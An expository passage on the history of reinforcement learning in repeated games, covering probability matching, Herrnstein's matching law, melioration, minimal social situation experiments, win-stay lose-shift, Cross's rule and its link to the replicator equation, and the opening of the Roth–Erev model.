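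Some learners nevertheless end up guessing the rarer light forever. They are rewarded three times in ten, and each reward makes them more likely to guess it again and less likely to find out how good the other light is. Their failures don't push them back. If a learner with *a* = 0.5 starts with a 0.5 probability of guessing left, and its first few successes all come from guessing right, that probability falls to 0.25, then 0.125, then 0.0625. These numbers shrink so fast that their sum is finite, so there is a real chance that the learner never guesses left again. By contrast, a player who chooses in proportion to running totals of payoffs keeps returning to every action.

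Atkinson and Estes derive an extreme case. If learners start out uncommitted, commit completely the first time a result takes effect, and never undo a commitment, they lock on the worse answer with probability 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. Smaller steps make this much less likely, since no short run of luck can then decide the matter. For a reward-only learner who starts at 0.5, the chances are approximately as follows:

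| Step size *a* | Chance of locking on the rarer light |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 15% |
| 0.2 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 0.01% |

Smaller steps make learning slower. On the average trend, a learner's choice probability takes about 115 trials to rise from 0.5 to 0.99 at *a* = 0.1, compared with about 23 at *a* = 0.5.

Reward-only learners still win more often on average than matchers. At *a* = 0.5, 85 percent of them eventually win 70 percent of the time and 15 percent win 30 percent of the time, for an average of 64 percent. Matchers, who also learn from failures, average 58 percent. But if the lights' odds were swapped after the reward-only learners had locked in, they would keep choosing the same light, while matchers could adjust.

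The same thing can happen in a game if every payoff counts as a success. Two players who are satisfied with the 1 they each get from mutual defection may keep defecting and never discover that mutual cooperation would give them 3 each.

### Herrnstein's pigeons

In the guessing task, ignoring a light does not change its chance of coming on, but many real sources of reward build up while nobody is using them. In 1961, the psychologist Richard Herrnstein studied sources of this kind by giving hungry pigeons two keys to peck. Food became available at each key at unpredictable intervals and stayed available until the pigeon next pecked that key. Herrnstein kept the total at about 40 deliveries an hour and varied how he divided them between the keys. To discourage simple alternation, he prevented pecks from producing food for a second and a half after the pigeon switched keys.

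The pigeons divided their pecks in nearly the same proportions as the food. If *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the rates of pecking on the two keys and *R*₁ and *R*₂ the rates of food they bring, the matching law is

*B*₁ / (*B*₁ + *B*₂) = *R*₁ / (*R*₁ + *R*₂)

When one key produced about 27 food deliveries an hour and the other about 13, the law predicted that the first would get about two-thirds of the pecks.

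In 1970 Herrnstein extended the law to a single response. He assumed that an animal always has other things to do, such as grooming or looking around, and that these bring rewards of their own at some rate *R*ₑ. If *k* is the rate of responding when nothing else is worth doing, then

*B* = *kR* / (*R* + *R*ₑ)

Suppose *k* is 100 pecks a minute and the other activities are worth 10 food deliveries an hour. The pigeon then pecks 50 times a minute when pecking produces 10 deliveries an hour, 75 times when it produces 30, and 90 times when it produces 90. If the other activities improve until they are worth 30 deliveries an hour, a pigeon whose pecking still produces 30 slows from 75 pecks a minute to 50. Unlike Thorndike's law, Herrnstein's quantitative law of effect therefore makes the strength of a response depend on what else is available.

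Despite the similar names, the matching law does not predict probability matching. Vulkan (2000), in *An Economist's Perspective on Probability Matching*, complains that people disagree about what "probability matching" means, and Newell and colleagues warn against confusing it with the matching law. Suppose left is correct 70 percent of the time and right 30 percent. Someone who guesses left in 70 of 100 trials wins about 49 times on left and 9 times on right. Left then brings 84 percent of the wins for 70 percent of the guesses, which violates the matching law. The law holds in this task only if the person always makes the same guess.

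The matching law describes where behaviour settles, but not how it gets there. In *Deconstructing law of effect*, Gallistel points out that rewards need not strengthen anything. An animal could follow a fixed policy, such as dividing its time among places in proportion to the income it expects from each, with rewards only supplying new information. According to Gallistel, researchers have rarely tried to distinguish these possibilities.

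### Melioration

Herrnstein and William Vaughan proposed in 1980 that animals match because they keep shifting towards whatever currently pays better for the effort spent on it. They called this melioration. Zschache (2016), in *Melioration Learning in Two-Person Games*, gives their formal version, in which the share of choices going to option 1 changes at a rate

d*p*₁/d*t* = *f*(*v*₁ − *v*₂)

Here *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the local rates of return, meaning the reward from each option divided by the time spent on it, and *f* is an increasing function that is zero at zero. A pigeon that splits its pecks equally between keys paying 27 and 13 deliveries an hour gets about twice as much per peck from the first. It shifts towards the first key until the returns per peck are equal. This happens when about two-thirds of its pecks go to that key, which is the share given by the matching law.

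A meliorating learner compares present returns and ignores how its choices affect later ones. Tunney and Shanks (2002), in *A re‐examination of melioration and rational choice*, built a task around this weakness. Option A always pays more on the current choice, but choosing it lowers later payoffs from both options, so B pays more overall. The task is much like a prisoner's dilemma that a person plays against their own future self. For example, let *x* be the share of recent choices that went to A, and let A pay 6 − 4*x* and B pay 5 − 4*x*. A always pays one unit more than B, so melioration leads to choosing A every time, which pays 2 per choice, whereas always choosing B would pay 5.

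Zschache wrote a simple computer program to simulate melioration between two people. Each player tracked the average payoff from each action and chose the action with the higher average, except one time in ten, when the player chose at random. Ten thousand pairs played each of several games for 1,000 rounds, and each player saw only their own actions and payoffs.

In the prisoner's dilemma nearly all the pairs ended up defecting, apart from the random choices. The 4-3-1-0 game shows why. Suppose two players have cooperated for ten rounds, each averaging 3 from cooperation. One then tries defection at random, earns 4, and keeps defecting. The partner now earns 0 from each round of cooperation, and after only twenty such rounds the partner's average for cooperation falls to 1, which is no better than what the partner has earned from trying defection. Once both are defecting, the first player's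 average for defection falls from 4 towards 1, but cooperating while the partner defects earns 0.

In coordination games, the pairs mostly settled on one of the pure equilibria. Which one depended partly on the payoffs when coordination failed. When a failed attempt at action A paid nothing and a failed attempt at B paid 10, almost all the pairs settled on B. In the game of chicken, where the worst result comes when neither player backs down, in most pairs one player learned to back down and the other did not.

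Matching pennies took longer, but over 20,000 rounds players chose each side about half the time, as in the mixed equilibrium. Zschache also simulated an inspection game between a criminal and an inspector. In its equilibrium, the severity of punishment has no effect on how often the criminal offends. Meliorating criminals eventually offended half the time under both light and heavy punishment. But they approached that rate from above under light punishment and from below under heavy punishment, so for a long while heavier punishment went with less crime. Laboratory experiments lasting only 15 rounds had also found less crime under heavier punishment.

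Zschache's players never settled in Shapley's game, a variant of rock-paper-scissors in which both players get nothing if they choose the same action. Each of the three actions became popular in turn and then declined. The swings did not get smaller, and each cycle took longer than the one before, presumably because a player who averages over the whole past needs more and more new results to shift the average.

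## First tests between people, 1956 to 2010

In the guessing tasks of the 1950s, chance determined which light came on. In 1956 the psychologists Sidowski, Wyckoff and Tabory replaced chance with another person. Two college students sat in separate booths with electrodes on one hand. Each had two buttons and a counter, and tried to score as many points as possible. One button gave the other student a point, and the second gave that student an electric shock. Neither student knew that the other existed. The psychologists called this a minimal social situation and hoped to explain what happened in it by reward and punishment alone, without mentioning awareness or understanding.

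Half of the students received strong shocks, at twice the weakest level they could feel, and half received shocks only 10 percent above that level. Siegel (1976), in *Development of Cooperation Between Children in the Minimal Social Situation*, reports that by the end, students in the strong-shock group rewarded each other on about 65 percent of their presses. Those in the weak-shock group did not improve. The evidence is somewhat weak because the increase was significant over the first five minutes but not the whole 25-minute session. The students could also press whenever they liked. Mitropoulos (2000), in *Learning under minimal information*, points out that people in these early experiments pressed hundreds of times within minutes while the experimenter wrote down four counts every 30 seconds. He also doubts that they failed to notice that another person was causing their results.

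In 1957 Sidowski found that players learned from points alone, but not from shocks alone. Most later experimenters added and subtracted points instead of using shocks, and had both players choose once per round.

### Mutual fate control

The social psychologists John Thibaut and Harold Kelley named the underlying game mutual fate control. In this table, a plus is a reward, a minus is a punishment, and the row player's result comes first.

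| | Other presses "reward" | Other presses "punish" |
|---|---|---|
| **Press "reward"** | +, + | −, + |
| **Press "punish"** | +, − | −, − |

A player's choice does not affect their own result in the same round. *Learning to Cooperate Without Awareness in Multiplayer Minimal Social Situations* (Colman, Pulford and colleagues, 2010) gives an example. Alf packs either raisins or cheese for his son, and Beth packs either popcorn or peanuts for her daughter. The parents don't know that the children share their snacks at school. Alf's son is allergic to peanuts and Beth's daughter to cheese, so each parent's choice determines whether the other's child gets ill.

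Since nobody can gain by switching, all four outcomes are Nash equilibria, and equilibrium analysis gives no reason to expect one over another. The game is also a simplified prisoner's dilemma. If players of the 4-3-1-0 game care only whether a payoff reaches an aspiration level of 2, their game reduces to the table above, with cooperation as the "reward" button.

### Win-stay, lose-shift

Thibaut and Kelley suggested in 1959 that players repeat a choice after a reward and switch after a punishment. This rule, win-stay, lose-shift, is the Bush–Mosteller rule with both step sizes equal to one. Two players who follow it exactly, and who choose at the same time, reach mutual reward by the third round from any start:

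| Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|
| reward, reward | reward, reward | reward, reward |
| punish, punish | reward, reward | reward, reward |
| reward, punish | punish, punish | reward, reward |
| punish, reward | punish, punish | reward, reward |

In the third row, the first player presses "reward" but receives a punishment, so switches to "punish". The second player receives a reward and keeps punishing. Both then receive punishments and switch to "reward". After that, both receive rewards and have no reason to switch again.

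Real pairs did much worse. In two experiments that Kelley and colleagues published in 1962, 11 of 30 pairs and 12 of 22 pairs settled on mutual reward. In a 1966 experiment by Rabinowitz, Kelley and Rosenblatt, only 3 of about 20 did. Sidowski and Kelley both found that players tended to repeat rewarded choices, but neither found that players tended to switch after punishment.

Players can reach mutual reward without the second half of the rule. Suppose that both always repeat a rewarded choice and toss a coin to choose after a punishment. If they also choose at random in the first round, they need seven more rounds on average to reach mutual reward, and then they stay there. They do need the first half, because a player who switches when both are being rewarded punishes the partner and ends the mutual reward.

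Siegel's own experiment casts some doubt on the rule. She tested 19 pairs of children in the first three grades, and ten pairs learned to reward each other without help. Yet the children followed win-stay, lose-shift only about half the time at first, and no more often later. Many had other habits, such as alternating between the buttons. When Siegel explained the rule to five pairs that had not learned, four cooperated immediately. The rule works for children who use it, but some pairs seem to learn to cooperate without it.

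### Taking turns

Better evidence for the rule comes from changing the order of moves. Suppose the players alternate, each responding to the partner's last move. Ann rewards Bob, and Bob punishes Ann. Ann switches to punishing, so Bob switches to rewarding. Ann, now rewarded, keeps punishing, so Bob switches back to punishing. Ann then switches back to rewarding, and Bob, now rewarded, keeps punishing, which returns them to where they started.

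When players take turns, mutual reward lasts if the first two moves both happen to be rewards. Otherwise it never arises, and the moves repeat the cycle reward, punish, punish without end. Players who move simultaneously escape the cycle because when both are punished, both switch at once.

Kelley and colleagues found that uninformed pairs learned better when they moved simultaneously than when they took turns. Players who take turns also wait longer for their results, but a control group with simultaneous moves and delayed results learned at the normal rate. Among pairs who knew how the game worked, those who took turns succeeded as often as those who moved simultaneously, though more slowly. They could presumably reason their way out of the cycle.

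### Players in a ring

Now let more than two players sit in a ring, each rewarding or punishing the next player round. Write 0 for "reward" and 1 for "punish". A player who receives a 0 repeats the last choice, and a player who receives a 1 switches. Each new choice is therefore the sum of the player's own last choice and the previous neighbour's, if 1 + 1 counts as 0:

*x*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = *x*ᵢ(*t*) + *x*ᵢ₋₁(*t*)  (mod 2)

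Applying this twice gives *x*ᵢ + 2*x*ᵢ₋₁ + *x*ᵢ₋₂. Twice anything counts as 0, so after two rounds a player's choice is *x*ᵢ + *x*ᵢ₋₂. By the same argument, it is *x*ᵢ + *x*ᵢ₋₄ after four rounds and *x*ᵢ + *x*ᵢ₋₈ after eight. In a group of four, the player four places back is the same player, so after four rounds the sum is 0 and everyone presses "reward" from then on. Groups of 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on must therefore reach mutual reward within as many rounds as they have members.

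Odd-sized groups are easier to analyse by working backwards. Everyone presses "reward" in the next round only if each player's choice now matches the previous neighbour's, which means that all the choices are the same. If everyone is already pressing "reward", the group has already succeeded. If everyone is pressing "punish", each player must have differed from the previous neighbour one round earlier, so the choices must have alternated round the ring, which is impossible with an odd number of players. An odd-sized group therefore succeeds only if all its members happen to make the same first choice. With random first choices, the probability is 1/4 for three players, 1/16 for five and 1/64 for seven.

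Other even-sized groups reach mutual reward from a few starting points. The first choices must repeat every *k* places, where *k* is the largest power of two that divides the group's size. For six players, *k* is 2, and 4 of the 64 possible starts lead to mutual reward. Coleman, Colman and Thomas proved these results in 1990.

Earlier experimenters had tested such groups without this theory, and their results don't fit it well. In Kelley and colleagues' experiments, 28 groups of three and 14 groups of four pressed "reward" about half the time, as they would by chance. Smith and Murdoch reported in 1970 that 11 of 32 groups of three solved the problem, but none of 32 groups of four did. They had expected this because four people are less likely than three to all choose correctly at once.

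### Two hundred rounds for money

Colman and colleagues ran a more careful test with 85 students at the University of Leicester. The students formed ten pairs, five groups of three, five groups of four and five groups of six, and made 200 choices, each for 5 pence or nothing. Computers controlled the timing and added random delays so that waiting would not reveal that other people were involved. By the end, none of the students had guessed that they were.

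In pairs, the share of "reward" choices rose from 57 percent in the first 50 rounds to 67 percent in the last 50. The rise just missed significance in a conventional analysis of variance but was reliable in a time-series analysis, which uses the order of the rounds. The groups of three, four and six showed no learning, although groups of four should have succeeded within four rounds under the deterministic rule.

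Colman and colleagues explain this with a noisy version of win-stay, lose-shift. In their best-fitting simulation, players initially break the rule 20 percent of the time after a reward and 50 percent of the time after a punishment, so a punished player picks at random. Both error rates halve every 200 rounds. Simulated pairs then rise from 54 to 67 percent, while simulated groups of four stay at about 50 percent.

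Errors do more harm in larger groups because someone is more likely to err and the group takes longer to recover. If each player errs 20 percent of the time after a reward, two players who have reached mutual reward both stay there in the next round with probability 0.8², or 64 percent, while four players all do so with probability 0.8⁴, or 41 percent. After a single error, a pair returns to mutual reward in two rounds, but a group of four needs four rounds, during which someone will probably err again.

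The simulation matches the averages better than the errors. In real pairs, errors after rewards did fall, from 29 to 16 percent, but errors after punishments stayed between 45 and 56 percent. In the simulation, errors after punishments fall to about 27 percent by the last 50 rounds. If all the real pairs had made errors at the rates observed at the end, they would have pressed "reward" only a little more than half the time, but they pressed it 67 percent of the time. A few pairs had probably settled on mutual reward and raised the average while the others were still searching.

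Colman had earlier proved that mutual reward becomes certain in the long run, in groups of any size, if players always obey the rule when it leads to "reward" but only sometimes when it leads to "punish". But players who don't know which button is which can't limit this noise to the cases where the rule leads to "punish".

Three further experiments tested ways to help the players. Telling pairs that their computers were linked did not help, and they ended at 60 percent. In another experiment the players could talk for a minute after every ten rounds, and pairs reached 80 percent within 50 rounds. Two of the five groups of three there suddenly solved the problem after learning that their choices affected each other, which looks like insight rather than reinforcement. Groups of four still didn't learn. Larger stakes, a gain of £1 or a loss of 50 pence per round, did not clearly improve the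 results of groups of three or four.

### Reinforcement without convergence

Other versions of the law of effect predict different outcomes for pairs. Mitropoulos simulated the Roth–Erev rule, which combines running totals of payoffs with proportional choice. He set the payoffs at 1 and 0 and let the totals fade at various rates. At every rate, no more than a third of the simulated pairs had approached mutual reward after 1,000 rounds. When the totals faded by 10 percent a round, about a third of the pairs almost always rewarded each other, another third almost always punished each other, and in most of the rest one player rewarded while the other punished.

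These players learn nothing from a payoff of 0, because it adds nothing to either propensity and fading shrinks both in the same proportion, leaving the choice probabilities unchanged. Two players who always punish each other will continue to do so, much like the reward-only learners who get stuck choosing the rarer light.

Mitropoulos then had 17 pairs of students play 100 rounds for money. He told them they were playing a two-person game, but not what the payoff table was. The share of "reward" choices rose from about 54 to 66 percent, but this rise does not seem to reflect gradual learning. Five of the seven pairs that settled on mutual reward had done so by the ninth round, apparently through a lucky combination of early choices. The ten pairs that never settled showed no significant upward trend.

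Players in those ten pairs repeated their last choice 63 percent of the time after a reward and 58 percent of the time after a punishment, so the result had little effect on what they did next. They showed inertia, and many tried long runs of one button or strict alternation to see what would happen. One player pressed "punish" almost every time, believing that the two players had to make the same choice to be paid, and blamed the partner for not understanding.

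The Roth–Erev rule fitted the choices better than Mitropoulos's own rule, in which players experiment at random until one action has an unbroken record of success. But the Roth–Erev rule predicts slow drift towards stable habits, and he found little of that in either group of pairs. These players had theories about the game, and because their partners were testing theories too, the results each player saw were nearly impossible to interpret.

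### Predicting exact frequencies

At Stanford, Richard Atkinson and Patrick Suppes (1958) asked whether learning theory could predict how often two interacting people would choose each action. In *An Analysis of Two-Person Game Situations in Terms of Statistical Learning Theory*, they had 60 pairs of students spend 200 trials predicting which of two lights would come on. They told the students in each pair that they were working on separate problems. But the two students' choices together set the probability that one of them would be correct, and whenever one was correct, the other was incorrect.

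The model was one-element stimulus sampling, which here amounts to win-stay, lose-shift with inertia. A player repeats a correct choice, and after an incorrect one switches only with a fixed probability. The long-run shares of the two actions therefore depend on how often each one fails. If the first action fails 30 percent of the time and the second 60 percent, the player is twice as likely to switch away from the second and ends up choosing the first two-thirds of the time. As long as the failure rates are fixed, the switching probability affects how quickly the shares settle but not their final values. In the games, the failure rates depended on the partner, but the predictions still fell within narrow ranges.

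The table gives the percentage of trials on which each player chose the first action. The predictions assume that both players learn equally fast, and the observations come from the last 60 trials.

| Type of game | Player A: predicted | Player A: observed | Player B: predicted | Player B: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed strategies optimal | 60.0 | 60.5 | 63.3 | 64.9 |
| Pure strategies optimal | 66.7 | 67.0 | 61.1 | 60.2 |
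| First action never worse | 66.7 | 60.6 | 70.0 | 73.1 |

In the second and third games, the optimal strategy for both players was to choose the first action every time, but the player who chose it most often did so only 84 percent of the time. In the first game, the averages also differed clearly from the optimal mixtures.

The same model failed to predict the order of choices. It implies that the two players never switch at the same time, because one player is correct on every trial and should repeat that choice. But both switched on 10 to 31 percent of trials, depending on the game and on what they had just chosen.

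The students might have ignored the optimal strategies because they didn't know they were in a game. In a follow-up study, *Applications of a Markov Model to Two-Person Noncooperative Games*, Atkinson and Suppes told 44 pairs of students that each player's results depended on both players' choices. Both players could now be correct on the same trial. In one of the games, the only Nash equilibrium was for each player to choose the first action 20 percent of the time. The model predicted that one player would choose it 55 percent of the time and the other 28 percent. The students chose it 55 and 25 percent of the time.

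These predictions are impressive, but they don't show that people learned the way the model describes, because, as Atkinson and Suppes note, a model with gradually changing probabilities predicts exactly the same averages here. The students also saw only whether they had been correct, never the payoff table, and earned no money for being right. Suppes and Atkinson set out the wider theory in a 1960 book, *Markov Learning Models for Multiperson Interactions*.

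### Simpleton and Pavlov

Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah gave players more information. For their book *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1965), they had pairs of students play the dilemma 300 times in a row. Cooperation typically fell at first and recovered later. Partners also grew more alike. Many pairs settled into long runs of either mutual cooperation or mutual defection, so an average level of cooperation could hide two quite different kinds of pair.

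Rapoport and Chammah described a player by four probabilities of cooperating, one for each outcome of the previous round. A player who follows win-stay, lose-shift with an aspiration level of 2 cooperates after both players choose the same action and defects after they choose different ones. According to Colman and colleagues, Rapoport and Chammah had rediscovered Thibaut and Kelley's rule, and "rather unkindly called it Simpleton". The mathematicians Kraines and Kraines rediscovered the rule in 1989 and called it Pavlov because it resembles a reflex, and evolutionary game theorists kept that name.

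The name Simpleton has some justification. Against a partner who always defects, Simpleton alternates between cooperating for a payoff of 0 and defecting for 1, so it averages 0.5 while the partner averages 2.5. It would get 1 per round by always defecting. Against a partner who always cooperates, if Simpleton defects once by accident, it gets 4 and then keeps defecting.

Two Simpletons do well together. If one defects by mistake, that player gets 4 and defects again, while the other gets 0 and switches to defection. Both then get 1, are dissatisfied, and return to cooperation. Theorists later built this recovery into models of aspiration. Two players with trigger strategies would defect forever after the same mistake.

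## Cross's rule and the link to evolution, 1973 to 1997

In the late 1960s the economist John Cross set out to apply the Bush–Mosteller rule to business firms. In the *Preface* (1983) to his later book, Cross recalls that economists had great difficulty accepting the basic premises of learning theory. When he gave seminars on particular applications, the discussion often got stuck on points that a psychologist would have thought elementary.

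Governments and companies ask economists for advice on everything from food stamps to oil leases. In the *Introduction* (1983) to his book *A Theory of Adaptive Economic Behavior*, Cross complained that most of the people who ask would reject the idealized maximizer on whom the advice rests. Economists usually defended their models by saying that they work even though their assumptions are unrealistic. Cross used learning theory to reconcile optimization with the everyday evidence that people do not pursue their interests efficiently in the short run. His first article on the subject, *A Stochastic Learning Model of Economic Behavior* (Cross, 1973), began with probability matching and went on to a monopolist and a simple market. A shopkeeper who learns this way needs to know only which price the shop charged last week and what it earned, not how demand depends on price.

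### The rule

In the Bush–Mosteller rule, every success moves the probability by the same fraction of the remaining distance. Under Cross's rule, the fraction depends on the payoff. The modeller first scales all payoffs to lie between 0 and 1, and picks a step size α in the same range. If a player takes an action that had probability *p* and earns *u*, then

- the probability of that action becomes *p* + α*u*(1 − *p*)
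- the probability *q* of each other action becomes (1 − α*u*)*q*

A player with α = 0.2 who cooperates with probability 0.5 and earns 0.75 raises that probability to 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.575. A payoff of 0 changes nothing, and no payoff makes the chosen action less likely. Izquierdo and colleagues treat the rule as the special case of Bush–Mosteller learning in which every stimulus is positive. Even the payoff of 1 for mutual defection therefore counts as a small satisfaction, although Thorndike's law did not specify whether it should.

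### The expected change

A single round can raise or lower a player's probability of choosing an action, depending on what both players do. The average change has a simple form. For a player with two actions, *u* is the average payoff of the first action and *v* is that of the second, given the partner's current probabilities.

1. With probability *p* the player takes the first action, which raises *p* by α*u*(1 − *p*) on average.
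2. With probability 1 − *p* the player takes the second action, which lowers *p* by α*vp* on average.
3. The expected change is therefore *p* × α*u*(1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*) × α*vp*, which equals α*p*(1 − *p*)(*u* − *v*).
4. The player's average payoff is *m* = *pu* + (1 − *p*)*v*, so *u* − *m* = (1 − *p*)(*u* − *v*).
5. Substituting this into line 3 gives

expected change in *p* = α*p*(*u* − *m*)

With more than two actions, the other actions together contribute *m* − *pu* to the average payoff. The expected change is then α*p*[*u*(1 − *p*) − (*m* − *pu*)], which again simplifies to α*p*(*u* − *m*).

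So an action becomes more likely, on average, exactly when it earns more than the player's average payoff. The player never compares the two and may not know either number. The rule has this effect because a better action gets a larger increase in probability each time the player takes it. The factor *p* appears because an action that the player rarely takes rarely gets this increase.

In the 4-3-1-0 dilemma, dividing the payoffs by 4 gives 1, 0.75, 0.25 and 0. If both players cooperate with probability one half, the four outcomes are equally likely:

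| Outcome | Scaled payoff | Change in the player's probability of cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 0.75 | +0.375α |
| Player cooperates, partner defects | 0 | 0 |
| Player defects, partner cooperates | 1 | −0.5α |
| Both defect | 0.25 | −0.125α |

The last column averages −0.0625α, which matches the formula. Cooperation earns 0.375 on average and the player earns 0.5 overall, so the expected change in the probability of cooperating is α × 0.5 × (0.375 − 0.5) = −0.0625α. Defection earns 0.25 more than cooperation whatever the partner does, so the expected change is negative at every probability strictly between 0 and 1.

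### The same equation in biology

Biologists had arrived at this formula from a different direction. In evolutionary game theory, as Izquierdo (2008), in *Advancing Learning and Evolutionary Game Theory with an Application to Social Dilemmas*, explains, players don't choose or learn. Each animal always uses the same strategy, and payoffs usually stand for Darwinian fitness, roughly the number of offspring. Types that do better than average leave more offspring and become more common. If a type makes up a share *p* of the population, earns *u*, and the population earns *m* on average, its share changes at the rate

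d*p*/d*t* = *p*(*u* − *m*)

This is the replicator equation. Benaïm and Weibull (2003), in *Deterministic Approximation of Stochastic Evolution in Games*, cite Taylor and Jonker (1978) and Taylor (1979) among its main versions. If half the animals in a population cooperate and half defect, and they meet at random for the scaled payoffs above, the share of cooperators falls at a rate of 0.0625 per unit of time.

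The equation applies to two learners if each player is treated as a separate population. The first player's probability of cooperating is then the share of cooperators in the first population, whose members meet only members of the second.

### What Börgers and Sarin proved

The expected change of −0.0625α is an average, and none of the four possible changes in the table above equals it. In 1997 the economists Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin proved that learners nevertheless stay close to the replicator equation under certain conditions. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, states the theorem as follows. As the step size α shrinks towards zero, with time measured so that one unit contains 1/α rounds, the learners' probabilities converge to the solution of the replicator equation over any fixed, finite stretch of time.

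The reason is that many small random steps largely cancel, while the average drift adds up. In the dilemma, the equation lowers cooperation from 0.5 to about 0.44 in one unit of time. The approximate random scatter around that value depends on how many rounds the unit contains:

| Step size α | Rounds in one unit of time | Change under the equation | Typical random deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | −0.06 | 0.10 |
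| 0.01 | 100 | −0.06 | 0.03 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | −0.06 | 0.003 |

At a step size of 0.1, the scatter is larger than the drift, so the equation predicts any one pair poorly, though it still gives roughly the average over many pairs. At 0.0001, nearly every pair follows the equation closely but needs 10,000 rounds to move by six percentage points, and few laboratory experiments last more than a few hundred rounds.

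### Why the long run differs

The theorem applies to a fixed stretch of time as the steps shrink. If the step size is fixed instead and play goes on forever, the result can be quite different.

Under the equation, the probability of cooperating in the dilemma falls toward zero whenever both players sometimes defect at the start. With α = 0.1, it takes about 184 rounds to fall from 0.5 to 0.01. But actual learners can also settle into mutual cooperation, much as reward-only learners in the guessing task can settle on the rarer light. If both players cooperate with probability 0.9, they both cooperate in 81 percent of rounds, and each then becomes more cooperative. The expected change is negative only because in another 9 percent of rounds the player defects against a cooperator, earns the top payoff, and becomes less likely to cooperate by 0.9α. If neither player defects for a while, both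 probabilities move closer to 1 and defection becomes even less likely.

If two players each start with a cooperation probability of one half, the chance that both cooperate in every round is about 18 percent at α = 1, 4 percent at α = 0.5, and one in six million at α = 0.1. The total chance of ending in cooperation is higher, since they can also defect a few times before settling into it. This chance is above zero for any fixed step size, although mutual cooperation is not a Nash equilibrium of the stage game.

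Hopkins and Posch (2003), in *Attainability of Boundary Points under Reinforcement Learning*, credit Börgers and Sarin themselves with showing that learning with constant steps may end at such a point. Ianni (2011), in *Learning Strict Nash Equilibria through Reinforcement*, regards this as a serious defect. If players have almost learned an equilibrium in which each would lose by switching, it seems a basic requirement that they go on to learn it fully, but Cross's rule doesn't guarantee this.

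The gap is wider in games where the equation never reaches a pure action. In matching pennies with payoffs of 0.8 for a win and 0.2 for a loss, two players who start at one half stay there under the equation, and from any other mixed start their probabilities follow a closed loop. Garrido-Merchán computed a similar loop for rock-paper-scissors in a single population. The shares started at 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25. After 50,000 small steps, their product was still almost exactly 0.035, and the share of rock was back near its starting value.

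Two Cross learners in matching pennies eventually stop circling and each settle on one action. Their random steps keep moving them from one loop to another, and the steps shrink toward zero only as both players become certain of their actions. One player then wins every round and earns 0.8, while the other loses every round and earns 0.2, which still reinforces the losing action. Smaller steps delay this outcome but don't prevent it.

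How long the postponement lasts depends on the game. Benaïm and Weibull study large populations in which one individual at a time reconsiders its strategy, so the process also moves in small, constant steps. They show that once such a population is near a stable resting point of its equation, the time it stays there grows exponentially with the population's size. The slow learners that Izquierdo and colleagues simulated are similar, because the 37 percent cooperation at which they lingered is a stable resting point of the equation for their rule.

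### Learning is not quite evolution

The result supports part of what Cross wanted. Against a partner whose behaviour doesn't change, a Cross learner's average payoff rises in expectation by α*p*(1 − *p*)(*u* − *v*)² per round, which is never negative. So a player can tend to improve without calculating anything. When both players learn, however, their payoffs can fall. In the dilemma, each player drifts towards defection because it earns more at the moment, and under the equation both players' average payoffs fall from 2 points to 1.

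Börgers and Sarin's theorem also lets researchers apply what biologists and economists already know about the replicator equation to Cross's rule. Benaïm and Weibull cite two such results. If a path starts with every action in use and settles, it settles at a Nash equilibrium. Actions that are always worse than some alternative die out even if the path never settles. Cross learners with small steps show both tendencies for as long as the approximation holds, but neither guarantees where they end up.

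Learners may not end up where evolution would take them, even without the effects of randomness, because the familiar results about evolution often concern one population, while two learners correspond to two. Garrido-Merchán gives the standard example of hawks and doves. Two hawks fight and get −1 each, two doves share and get 1 each, and a hawk that meets a dove gets 2 while the dove gets 0. In one population, if 60 percent are hawks, a hawk earns 0.2 on average and a dove 0.4, so hawks become rarer. The population settles at half hawks and half doves.

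Suppose Ann and Bob play the same game repeatedly, with the payoffs rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. If Ann plays hawk with probability 0.6 and Bob with probability 0.4, Ann does better as a hawk and Bob does better as a dove. Each moves further in that direction until, under the equation, Ann always plays hawk and Bob always plays dove. The even mixture is therefore unstable between two repeated players, although it is stable in a population. In a population of learners, two groups with the same average behaviour can contain very different individuals. Lahkar and Seymour (2013), in *Reinforcement learning in population games*, therefore track the whole distribution of mixed strategies in a population of Cross learners, and find that the ordinary replicator equation describes only a special case.

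Processes that share a limiting equation can still behave differently when their steps are large. *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics* (2024) compares three processes that approach the replicator equation as their steps shrink: competition within a species, imitation of others, and a learning rule that weights actions exponentially by their past payoffs. In a simple game with two actions, competition within a species always converges to a Nash equilibrium. With large steps, imitation can converge, cycle or become chaotic, and the learning rule becomes fully chaotic.

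Researchers still use the replicator equation as a stand-in for learning. *A potentialization algorithm for games with applications to multi-agent learning* (2026), for example, uses it to simulate agents that follow Q-learning, a rule that keeps an estimate of what each action is worth. But Garrido-Merchán explains that Q-learning with logit choice leads to the replicator equation plus a second term, which pushes all actions towards equal probability much as mutation would. Q-learning matches this combined equation exactly only if the learner updates its estimates for all actions at once. A learner that updates only the estimate for the action it took follows the combined equation approximately.

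How a modeller scales the payoffs also affects Cross's own rule more than the equation suggests. If the modeller adds 4 to every payoff in the dilemma and divides by 8 instead of 4, the differences between actions halve, so the equation follows the same path at half the speed. But a cooperator whose partner defects now receives a reward of 0.5 instead of 0. Two learners can therefore end up with one cooperating forever and the other defecting forever, which was impossible under the original scaling. This happens because no payoff counts as a failure under the rule. In a paper published in 2000, Börgers and Sarin gave the learner an aspiration level, so that payoffs below it count as failures.

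## Roth and Erev: adding up rewards, 1995 to 2007

Under Cross's rule, the same payoff changes a given choice probability by as much in the thousandth round as in the first. But people tend to learn quickly when a task is new and slowly once they have practised it. The economist Alvin Roth and the psychologist Ido Erev built this pattern into a rule in which players add up their rewards, so each new reward is a smaller part of the total. *Learning in Extensive-Form Games* (Roth and Erev, 1995) applied the rule to three games that have similar equilibria but that people play very differently.

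### The basic rule

A player starts with a positive propensity for each action. After a round in which an action earns a payoff *x*,

- the propensity *q* of that action becomes *q* + *x*
- the propensities of all other actions stay the same
- the probability of each action is its propensity divided by the sum of all propensities

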